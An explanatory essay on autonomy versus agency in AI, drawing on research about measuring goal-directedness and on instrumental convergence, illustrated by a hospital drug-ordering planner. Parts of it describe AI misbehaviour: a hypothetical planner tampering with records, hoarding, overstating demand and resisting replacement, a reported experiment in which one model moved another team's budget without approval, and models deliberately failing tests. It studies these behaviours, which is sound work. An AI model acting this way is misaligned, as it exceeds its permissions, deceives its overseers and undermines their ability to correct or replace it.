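# Autonomous decision-making without goal-directed agents

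## What makes an autonomous system an agent

An autonomous system is a machine or program whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and driverless taxis are examples. An agent, in the sense that concerns AI safety researchers, is a system that chooses its actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Only some autonomous systems are agents, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

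The difference between an autonomous system and an agent matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agency. A capable system can achieve almost any outcome more easily if it has more resources and is unlikely to be switched off, so it may come to pursue these things as instrumental goals. This argument applies far less to a system that pursues no outcome. Some researchers therefore propose building systems that make decisions without being agents, or that are agents only to a small extent. Whether this can work depends on what agency consists of.

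### Acting without approval and acting for an outcome

Autonomy depends on the people around a system as much as on the system itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a system's designers intend it to run without its user's involvement. The paper's five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The same model with the same tools could operate at any level. On this account, a program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background unsupervised, has high autonomy and low agency. A program with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for guidance has more agency and less autonomy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives factory robots as an example of autonomy without agency, because they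 run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

"Autonomous" also has a stronger sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over it, and treats the ability to run unattended as a separate matter. By that standard, a hospital's ordering program is not autonomous, because the hospital can change it or turn it off. The weaker sense, the ability to run unattended, is more useful here because an unattended program can send a bad order even when somebody has the authority to stop it.

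Four familiar systems show how autonomy differs from agency. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It is autonomous because nobody approves each switch. It also seems to aim at something, and philosophers have long argued over whether it counts as a very simple agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes it as reactive, with its model of the room implicit in the design, because the engineer knew that heaters warm rooms but the device contains only the comparison. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests demonstrating this by connecting the thermostat's output to an air conditioner. The thermostat will then chill the room, because it responds to every drop in temperature with more cooling.

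An aircraft autopilot, in its basic modes, is a similar device. It measures how far the aircraft has strayed from a set altitude and heading, then uses a formula to move the control surfaces and reduce the error. A system is not an agent just because its decisions are important, even if hundreds of lives depend on them.

The chess engine is the reverse case. It clearly chooses by outcome, because it searches through possible moves and sequences of replies, then picks the move that leads to the position it rates highest. Yet an engine that only displays its chosen move to a human player, who may ignore it, has no autonomy.

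A language model agent is usually both autonomous and goal-directed. It consists of a large language model (a neural network trained on text to predict how it continues) inside a scaffold (program code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools). If a user tells it to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, it may search several sites, compare prices and pay without anyone checking the steps.

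### Policies, goals, horizons and rewards

A system's decision procedure turns its inputs into a choice of action, and its policy is the resulting mapping from situations to actions. The thermostat's policy fits on one line, while a driverless car's may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Every system that acts has a policy, so having one is not a sign of agency. A policy also doesn't immediately show whether planning produced it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of the research programme described below, contrasts a chess program that searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move at once. The paper counts both as planning, but describes the network's planning as implicit and learned in training.

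A goal is an outcome that a system favours over the alternatives, other things being equal. The planning horizon is how far into the future a system gives weight to consequences when it makes a choice. It differs from a model's time horizon, a figure AI researchers often quote, which is the length of task (by the time a skilled human would need) at which the model succeeds about half the time. Levine puts the time horizon at about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. This figure measures how hard a task a model can finish, so a system could score well on it while giving no weight to anything after the task ends.

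Reinforcement learning is the training method most closely tied to agency. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the system's policy to increase the total future reward it can expect, usually counting later rewards for less than earlier ones. Because rewards often depend on the effects of actions, the method tends to favour policies that behave as if they were pursuing outcomes. Reinforcement learning is not the only route to an agent, however; Chan and colleagues point out that language models can also perform planning tasks. A system trained on a certain reward also does not necessarily adopt that reward as its goal, which Levine regards as an unsolved problem for AI safety.

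### Five properties, each a matter of degree

Agency in the full sense combines at least five properties. A system can have some without the others.

The definition centers on choosing actions by their expected outcomes. A system can do this to a greater or lesser degree, because it can weigh some consequences and ignore the rest. A driverless car might choose its route by predicted arrival time but stop at red lights by a fixed rule, without predicting what would happen if it drove through.

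An agent also has a goal that persists across tasks. A chess engine selects moves to win the current game, but it has no goal once the game is over. A language model agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry a goal from one to the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that holding a goal requires a persistent state that records which outcome the system should favour, and designers can remove that state.

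The third property is a long planning horizon. The horizon is the next second for a controller, the end of the game for a chess engine, and possibly years for a system that manages investments. Chan and colleagues also include how much decisions depend on one another over time, as when an action today makes sense only as preparation for another next month.

Maximisation means taking the highest-scoring action available rather than one that is merely good enough. A system may stop searching at the first acceptable plan, or it may compare a hundred or a billion. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find actions, both good and bad, that its designers never thought of.

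The last property is a broad range of available actions. A thermostat has only two, while a language model with internet access can do a great many things by sending messages and running code. The number of tools is a poor measure of this range, though. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an extra tool adds agency only if it widens the set of outcomes the system can reach in the task at hand.

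Because the properties vary separately, it makes little sense to rank systems on a single scale. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless taxi gets 4 out of 5 on the first three and 2 on generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3 for both autonomy and generality when equipped with tools, so neither system is simply the greater agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) go further and treat each agent as a point in a space of seven capacities. A motion-sensitive light switch is near the bottom, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is somewhat higher.

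These lists overlap but differ. Chai and Railton count autonomy as one of the capacities, and Chan and colleagues include a near equivalent, the directness of a system's impact on the world. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it would obscure the question here, which is whether a designer can keep the autonomy and drop the rest. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that autonomy and goal-directedness together are too thin a basis for a concept of agency. The objection has some merit, and it is a reason to examine several properties separately, since we can tell little about what a system will do from whether it is classed as an agent.

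### LawZero's three pillars

The best-developed proposal for non-agentic AI is the Scientist AI, a predictor being designed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others at LawZero, a research organisation. The paper *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases agency on three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a chess-playing robot can move pieces. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one state of the world to another and to favour behaviour that leads to it. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

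Affordances correspond to the range of actions in the list of five. Goal-directedness covers choice by expected outcomes and the persistent goal. The planning horizon depends on both intelligence and goal-directedness, since a system needs intelligence to foresee distant effects and a preference about them for the foresight to influence its choice. Maximisation has no pillar of its own. Two systems could both prefer fewer shortages, for example, but differ in how far they would go to prevent one. The finer division is useful because some designs shorten the horizon or limit the search for the best action but leave a goal in place. The list leaves out intelligence on purpose because most of the designs in question are meant to keep it.

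The safety argument is that a system is dangerous only when it has all the pillars at once. A highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that removing any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. The 2026 version claims only that removal "substantially reduces the associated risks".

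The modest version is easier to accept. Pillars that come in degrees are seldom entirely absent, and the 2025 paper concedes that a system confined to an isolated computer can still act through the people who talk to it. Whether a system is an agent also depends on where its boundary lies. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model fitted to the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor, but that surrounding code can easily give it some. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes predicting what agents do from being an agent, and allows that people could use such a predictor as part of an agent. The whole system, which places the orders, may therefore have a property that one of its components lacks.

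### Two ways to run a pharmacy

A hospital might use an automatic system to decide each evening how many boxes of a drug to order, with no pharmacist signing off on the order. The storeroom holds 100 boxes, the wards use about 15 a day and never more than 40, and each order arrives before the wards open.

One version of the system is a planner, which the hospital scores on the number of days in a year without a shortage. Every evening it forecasts demand, compares possible sequences of orders and chooses the one with the highest expected score. If several tie, it chooses the one with the fewest deliveries. The other version follows a rule of ordering enough to bring stock back up to 100 whenever it falls below 40.

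Suppose 35 boxes are in stock on Thursday evening. The rule orders 65 more. The planner also orders 65, because it calculates that Friday's demand could exceed 35 and cause a shortage, and that filling the storeroom postpones the next delivery for as long as possible. With 40 or more boxes in stock, it would have waited, because one day's demand could not cause a shortage. Under these conditions the two systems make the same decision every evening, so a log of orders would not show which system had placed them.

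| Property | Planner | Reorder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by expected outcomes | Yes, by forecast shortages | No, it compares stock with 40 |
| Goal that persists across tasks | The year's score, carried from evening to evening | None |
| Planning horizon | Up to a year | None |
| Maximisation | Takes the best plan it finds | None |
| Range of actions | A number of boxes | A number of boxes |

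The rule and the planner agree because an engineer who knew the storeroom and the wards could have derived the rule by the same reasoning the planner uses. Someone considered the outcomes once, in advance, and the rule stores only the result.

The two systems would respond differently to changed circumstances. Suppose the supplier gives notice that deliveries will take three days longer. If the notice reaches the planner's forecasts, the planner starts to order earlier. The rule still orders only when stock falls below 40, and at 15 boxes a day a stock of 35 runs out on the third day. Suppose instead that the hospital lets the planner send messages to the wards and edit the stock records. A planner that searches widely enough may find that it can raise the count of days without a shortage by asking wards to postpone their requests or by altering the records. The rule cannot find either option,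 whatever permissions it has, because it does not compare actions by their results. It can fail in other ways, though. If someone types 4 in place of 40, the wards will run short and the rule will not correct itself.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that judging agency requires knowing how a system could act under other conditions, as well as observing what it does. A sceptic can reply that the ordering rule also has a goal, which is to keep stock between 40 and 100. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, show how easily such descriptions can be applied. Even a broken thermostat that always sends the signal to set the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. They conclude that any verdict on agency depends on prior choices about what counts as meaningful goal pursuit.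 That seems right, but the choice still matters. For someone concerned with safety, the useful test is whether the orders change when the link between orders and shortages changes, though turning that test into a measurement takes more work.

Because the planner compares actions by their expected results, it can both cope with a late supplier and tamper with the records. A hospital that wants the first ability without the second might shorten the planner's horizon, limit the actions it can take, have it settle for a good enough order, or replace it with a forecast and a rule. Each change removes some of the five properties and leaves others. The question is which properties a designer can remove while the system still makes useful decisions, and which dangers are removed with them.

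## How goal-directedness is defined and measured

An engineer can read the pharmacy's reorder rule and see that it contains no forecast and no ranking of outcomes, but nobody can yet read a large neural network that way. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions of goal-directedness that apply whatever a system is made of, and for experiments that quantify it.

### Coherence arguments

Some writers on AI risk have argued that any sufficiently capable system will behave as if it had a goal, because inconsistent choices lead to avoidable losses. For example, a purchasing program might prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay one euro each time it switches to a supplier it prefers. If it started with A, it would pay one euro to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to return to A, losing three euros and ending with its original contract. Researchers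 call arguments based on such cases coherence arguments.

The best-known formal version, which Levine presents, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It places four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known odds over a set of outcomes. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are not circular. Small changes in the odds do not abruptly reverse them. If it prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change that preference. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and preferred the lottery with the higher expected utility (the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability). Levine suggests that competition may favour such agents over time, since an agent with circular preferences ends up poorer.

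*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs how people reasoned from coherence arguments to AI risk. They reasoned that a system does best to assign consistent values to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total, so an advanced AI will tend to do whatever makes its favoured outcomes more likely.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the conclusion does not follow. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. For any policy, let the utility of an action be 1 if the policy would choose it after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the maximum at every step. By this standard, a robot that only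 twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is the reorder rule, which earns 1 every evening for ordering what it prescribes. Neither has any reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off, so knowing only that a system maximises expected utility does not tell us whether it is dangerous.

The construction works because it lets utility depend on the whole history, including the actions themselves. If utility could depend only on the state of the world, such as how many wards are without the drug, it would be much harder to find a utility function that fits a twitching robot, apart from the trivial one that values all states equally. But the theorem does not include that restriction, so anyone who claims that the system cares about states of the world has to argue for it separately.

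*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and proposes a repair, which is to call a system goal-directed when a description in terms of a goal predicts its behaviour more compactly than other descriptions do. Shah's artificial utility function fails that standard because writing it down takes as long as writing down the policy. Grace defends the claim that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. That is plausible for a system that already has some preferences about outcomes, since removing the inconsistencies would make it pursue them more effectively. The reorder rule has no such preferences and never pays to end up back where it started, so it has no inconsistencies to remove. The case for expecting goals in AI systems therefore has to rest on how people train and use them, not on the theorem.

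### The intentional stance

The idea that a goal is a useful description goes back to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals because this helps to predict what it will do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain that people resort to this stance when a system is too complex to describe in terms of its physics or design. For example, it is easier to predict that a chess engine will take an undefended queen by assuming it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its chips. On this view, different attributions of goals can be equally valid, provided each one predicts successfully in its own context.

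The stance is less helpful for deciding which systems to worry about. The planner and the reorder rule place the same orders under the original conditions, so the description "it wants to avoid shortages with few deliveries" predicts both equally well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, so a definition that considers only what a system actually does may count it as an agent.

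### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose identifying agents by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. An agent would adapt its policy. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not grow to fill a wider pipe.

In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can set off left or right across ice. It goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. Setting off right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and setting off left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way with probability 0.75, these two results swap. A mouse that is after the cheese should then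 set off left, while one that turns right out of habit will keep turning right. The mouse has to know about the change, so the experimenter keeps the new ice in place over many trials and lets it learn.

In the full procedure, the experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which decisions change. The experimenter then cuts the altered variable off from everything it affects. If the system still responds to changes in that variable, it values the variable for its own sake. If not, it values the variable only as a means to something else, as the mouse values its position only because of the cheese.

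In the pharmacy example, the supplier's notice of slower deliveries is a test of this kind, which the planner passes and the rule fails. Cutting a link can also show what the planner aims at. Suppose its score counts days without a *recorded* shortage, and the hospital tells it that the records will now show full supply whatever the wards receive. A planner that aims to keep the wards supplied orders as before. For one that aims at the records, all orders now score the same, so it orders nothing, because it breaks ties in favour of fewer deliveries.

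The rule passes the test if the system includes the engineer who wrote it. An engineer who had known about slow deliveries would have chosen a number higher than 40, so the rule and its author together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and its designers, and of most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Such a policy generally stops adapting once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A frozen network can therefore fail the test and still carry out a harmful strategy that training selected. A language model is harder to classify because it can respond to a change described in its instructions without retraining.

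Kenton and colleagues also used the test to find a flaw in a content recommender design that others had judged safe. The recommender maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly fit the user model to past clicks, in which case its predictions reflect how recommendations change people. The recommender's policy then depends on how its users can be swayed, which on this account makes its influence on them goal-directed. Analysts can make a similar mistake with a standard reinforcement learning design, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If they treat only the critic as an agent, they will conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, although the actor and critic together clearly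 have one.

Passing the test shows that a system chooses by expected outcomes, but not how far ahead it plans, whether its goal lasts beyond the task, or how broad its range of actions is. The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the variable a system values, the procedure will label that variable's causes as the goal.

### A score for goal-directedness

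A system can pursue a goal wholeheartedly or half-heartedly, and its results alone do not show which, because a poor result may reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a team that includes Shah, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

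goal-directedness = (actual − baseline) / (attainable − baseline)

Goal-directedness is (actual − baseline) / (attainable − baseline), where "actual" is the system's average score on a task, "baseline" is the average score from choosing actions at random, and "attainable" is the average score the system would get if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose random actions score 2, full use of a model's abilities would score 10, and the model scores 8. Its goal-directedness is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. A weaker model that also scores 8 but could not have done better gets 1. A negative figure means the system does worse than chance, and a figure above 1 means the experimenters have underestimated its abilities.

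Nobody can observe the attainable score directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting tasks into subtasks. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the model was given the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build those towers while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this and withheld the heights. The researchers tested each skill separately, such as estimating one block's height, and recorded the errors.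 They then simulated each task 10,000 times to find how a model would score if it made errors of the same size in the full task.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on tasks that involved measuring was too small to be certain. The most common failing was haste. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models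 when they also had to plan the tower, which lowered their scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block tower, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but even with encouragement, it stayed well below its attainable score. The length of the text the models had to keep track of did not explain the shortfall, at least for the Gemini models, which generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one.

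All eight models are old by now, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. A more basic limit is that the score measures how fully a system's behaviour serves a given goal, on the assumption that the system is the sort of thing that could try harder. Even the pharmacy's reorder rule would score 1 on days without a shortage, because it already does as well as it can. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements may put little effort into any goal, or training may have given it a competing preference for finishing quickly.

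### Looking inside a model

Researchers have to look inside a system to learn whether it represents a goal or only behaves as if it had one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten random grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

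The model chose an optimal move every time on open grids and 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The swap is a small causal test because it requires the model to travel in the opposite direction.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all of its attempts. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer who saw only these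 trajectories might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before the model began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, it identified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It identified walls poorly, but its top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two cells on average.

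With the reconstructed map, the researchers could ask whether a wrong move made sense given what the model apparently believed.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
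| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This supports the view that many of its errors came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the true grid explained the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did at every grid size, which is unexpected if the map captures that representation. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which assigned each imprecisely represented position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed map matched the moves better than the true grid did, although extra candidates also make a match easier to find.

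Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activity recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Other studies have also found signs of planning inside trained networks.

The evidence that the model's internal map causes its moves is weak. If the model uses the map to choose its moves, changing the map should change them. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different place. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the chosen action. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had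 detected the map did not change the moves. The probes therefore found information about the goal, but they did not show that the model used it in that form.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They hold that attempts to do so measure only how well an observer's formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

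Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that searches optimally. The formula of Everitt and colleagues is undefined here, as it should be, because the attainable score equals the baseline and the division is by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that taking capabilities into account might deal with some of these cases.

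The argument about granularity is that behaviour does not show how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might want the cheese now or want to claim it for later. Its run is consistent with all these goals. Observers also cannot always separate a system's goal from its beliefs because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. A hospital whose planner orders too much cannot tell from the orders whether the planner gives great weight to shortages or overestimates demand.

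Other agents make goal-directedness even harder to measure. If two mice are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measures designed for a single agent in a passive environment may not work in markets or offices with many agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that no common signature exists. The result casts doubt on finding goals in raw weights, but it has less bearing on the grid-world probes,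 which decoded the goal's approximate position from a single model's activity while it worked.

The objection is right that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on how the system is described. Kenton and colleagues accept that it depends on the variables in the analysis, and Abel and colleagues similarly hold that agency depends on a frame of reference. But this does not make the measurement arbitrary. An object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once people agree on the frame, they can measure the speed correctly or incorrectly. Whether the planner's orders change when the supplier slows down is a fact about the planner, and so is whether it stops ordering when the records no longer depend on the shelves. The second experiment also shows how to answer the argument from granularity in a particular case. The goals "supplied wards" and "records of supplied wards" fit the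 same orders until an experiment separates them, and the difference matters because only the second goal gives the planner a reason to falsify records. However, no finite set of experiments will separate every pair of possible goals, so a measured goal is always one that fits better than the alternatives tested, and untested alternatives may fit equally well.

### Whether a test can show that no goal is present

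None of these methods can establish that a trained network has no goals, which is what a designer who wants a system without goals would need to know. Any behaviour is consistent with coherence, so coherence cannot show that goals are absent. If the intentional stance yields no useful prediction, the observer may not have thought of the right goal. A low score on Everitt and colleagues' measure shows that a system did not fully use its abilities to pursue the goal in the prompt, but a system with a different goal would be expected to score low too. A probe may fail because it is too simple, as the linear probe did in the grid-world study.

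The causal test matches the definition of an agent most closely, because it checks whether a system's behaviour depends on outcomes. However, a system's failure to adapt is evidence only about the changes that the experimenters made and the system had information about. Arghal and colleagues add that all behavioural tests are limited because a system with hidden goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so serves those goals.

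The reorder rule is different because people can read all of it. It compares the stock figure with 40, and changes to the supplier, the wards or the records can affect that comparison only by changing the stock figure. The assurance comes from the rule's design and does not cover the staff or software that might rewrite it.

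## How goal-directed agents decide, and how they have failed

A goal-directed agent has a goal and a model of the world, which is whatever lets it predict the effects of its actions. In each cycle, it generates candidate plans, predicts where each would lead, and takes the first step of the plan with the best expected outcome. It then records the result and, if something has blocked the plan, makes a new one. Replanning lets the agent get around obstacles that nobody foresaw, which is a large part of its usefulness, but also obstacles that people put there on purpose.

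### From goal to action

In the pharmacy example, the planner's model of the world is its forecast of demand and deliveries, and it compares plans by their expected number of days without a shortage. Suppose that on the Thursday evening with 35 boxes in stock, it forecasts a 4% chance that Friday's demand will exceed 35. The expected number of shortage-free days for Friday is 0.96 if it waits and 1 if it orders now, so it orders 65 boxes. If the supplier replies that it can send only 20, the planner records this and compares plans again. It accepts the 20, because 55 boxes cover any single day's demand, and makes a new forecast on Friday evening.

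A language model agent goes through the same cycle in text. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, stresses that the model does nothing more. In its example, an email goes out only when the program that holds the account sends it. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The growing text serves as the agent's memory, sometimes along with files of notes.

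Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran ten models in a loop of this kind. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running at full speed despite a budget shortfall. GLM-5.1 first scaled the service down, as the rules allowed, and found it was still 500 credits short. It then moved 500 credits from another team's budget without the required approval, and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

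Any prediction and comparison of outcomes happens inside the model, since the scaffold does not calculate expected values. Observers therefore have to infer it from behaviour or the model's internal activity. The goal lasts only as long as the text that states it, unless the agent keeps notes or training has given the model goals of its own.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that a system with an objective would resist being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in 2012, arguing that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The incentive for self-preservation comes from the objective, as *SurvAIval* (Zhang,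 Li and colleagues, 2026) puts it, so the argument does not assume a survival instinct.

The pharmacy's planner has such incentives. Suppose the supplier sometimes fails to deliver for several days. At 15 boxes a day, a stock of 40 lasts two days and a full storeroom lasts six, so the planner gains from filling the storeroom every evening, and from a second storeroom if it can request one. This may leave other hospitals short, but the planner's score covers only its own wards.

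When the drug is scarce, a hospital can get more of it by overstating demand. If the supplier sends each hospital two-thirds of its forecast, a hospital that honestly forecasts 15 boxes receives 10, while one that forecasts 24 receives 16, enough for an average day.

Suppose the hospital plans to replace the planner on 1 October, with 92 days of the year left. If the score counts only the days when the planner is in charge, the planner loses up to 92 points by being replaced, so it benefits from almost any delay. If the score counts every day of the year, regardless of who places the orders, the planner gains from a delay only when it predicts that its successor would do worse, and it gains from leaving early when it predicts that the successor would do better. The planner's incentive to survive therefore depends heavily on which days the score counts, a detail that a designer might easily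 overlook.

The planner can hoard by choosing order quantities, but it can overstate demand only if it sends forecasts to the supplier, and it can delay its replacement only if it can influence the staff. The reorder rule does not compare outcomes, so it does not select any of these actions for their results.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The planner has no such values to restrain it, since its score counts only shortages. A language model trained on human writing may have absorbed some of these values, as GPT-5.5's behaviour suggests.

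### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made part of the argument mathematical. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount rate. Only the next state matters when γ is near 0, but the distant future counts almost as much as the present when γ is near 1.

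They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the best total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent is already there. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state receives that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can choose the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

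The main theorem is about how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up either shut down or settled in one of three rooms. A reward function gives each state a number, and the best of the four outcomes is the one with the highest number. If the numbers are reassigned among the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest of the four in a quarter of the reassignments, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the rest. Turner and colleagues proved that the share that avoids shutdown is at least half under quite general conditions. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this lower bound to three-quarters for a small environment like this one and extended the approach to systems that do not maximise.

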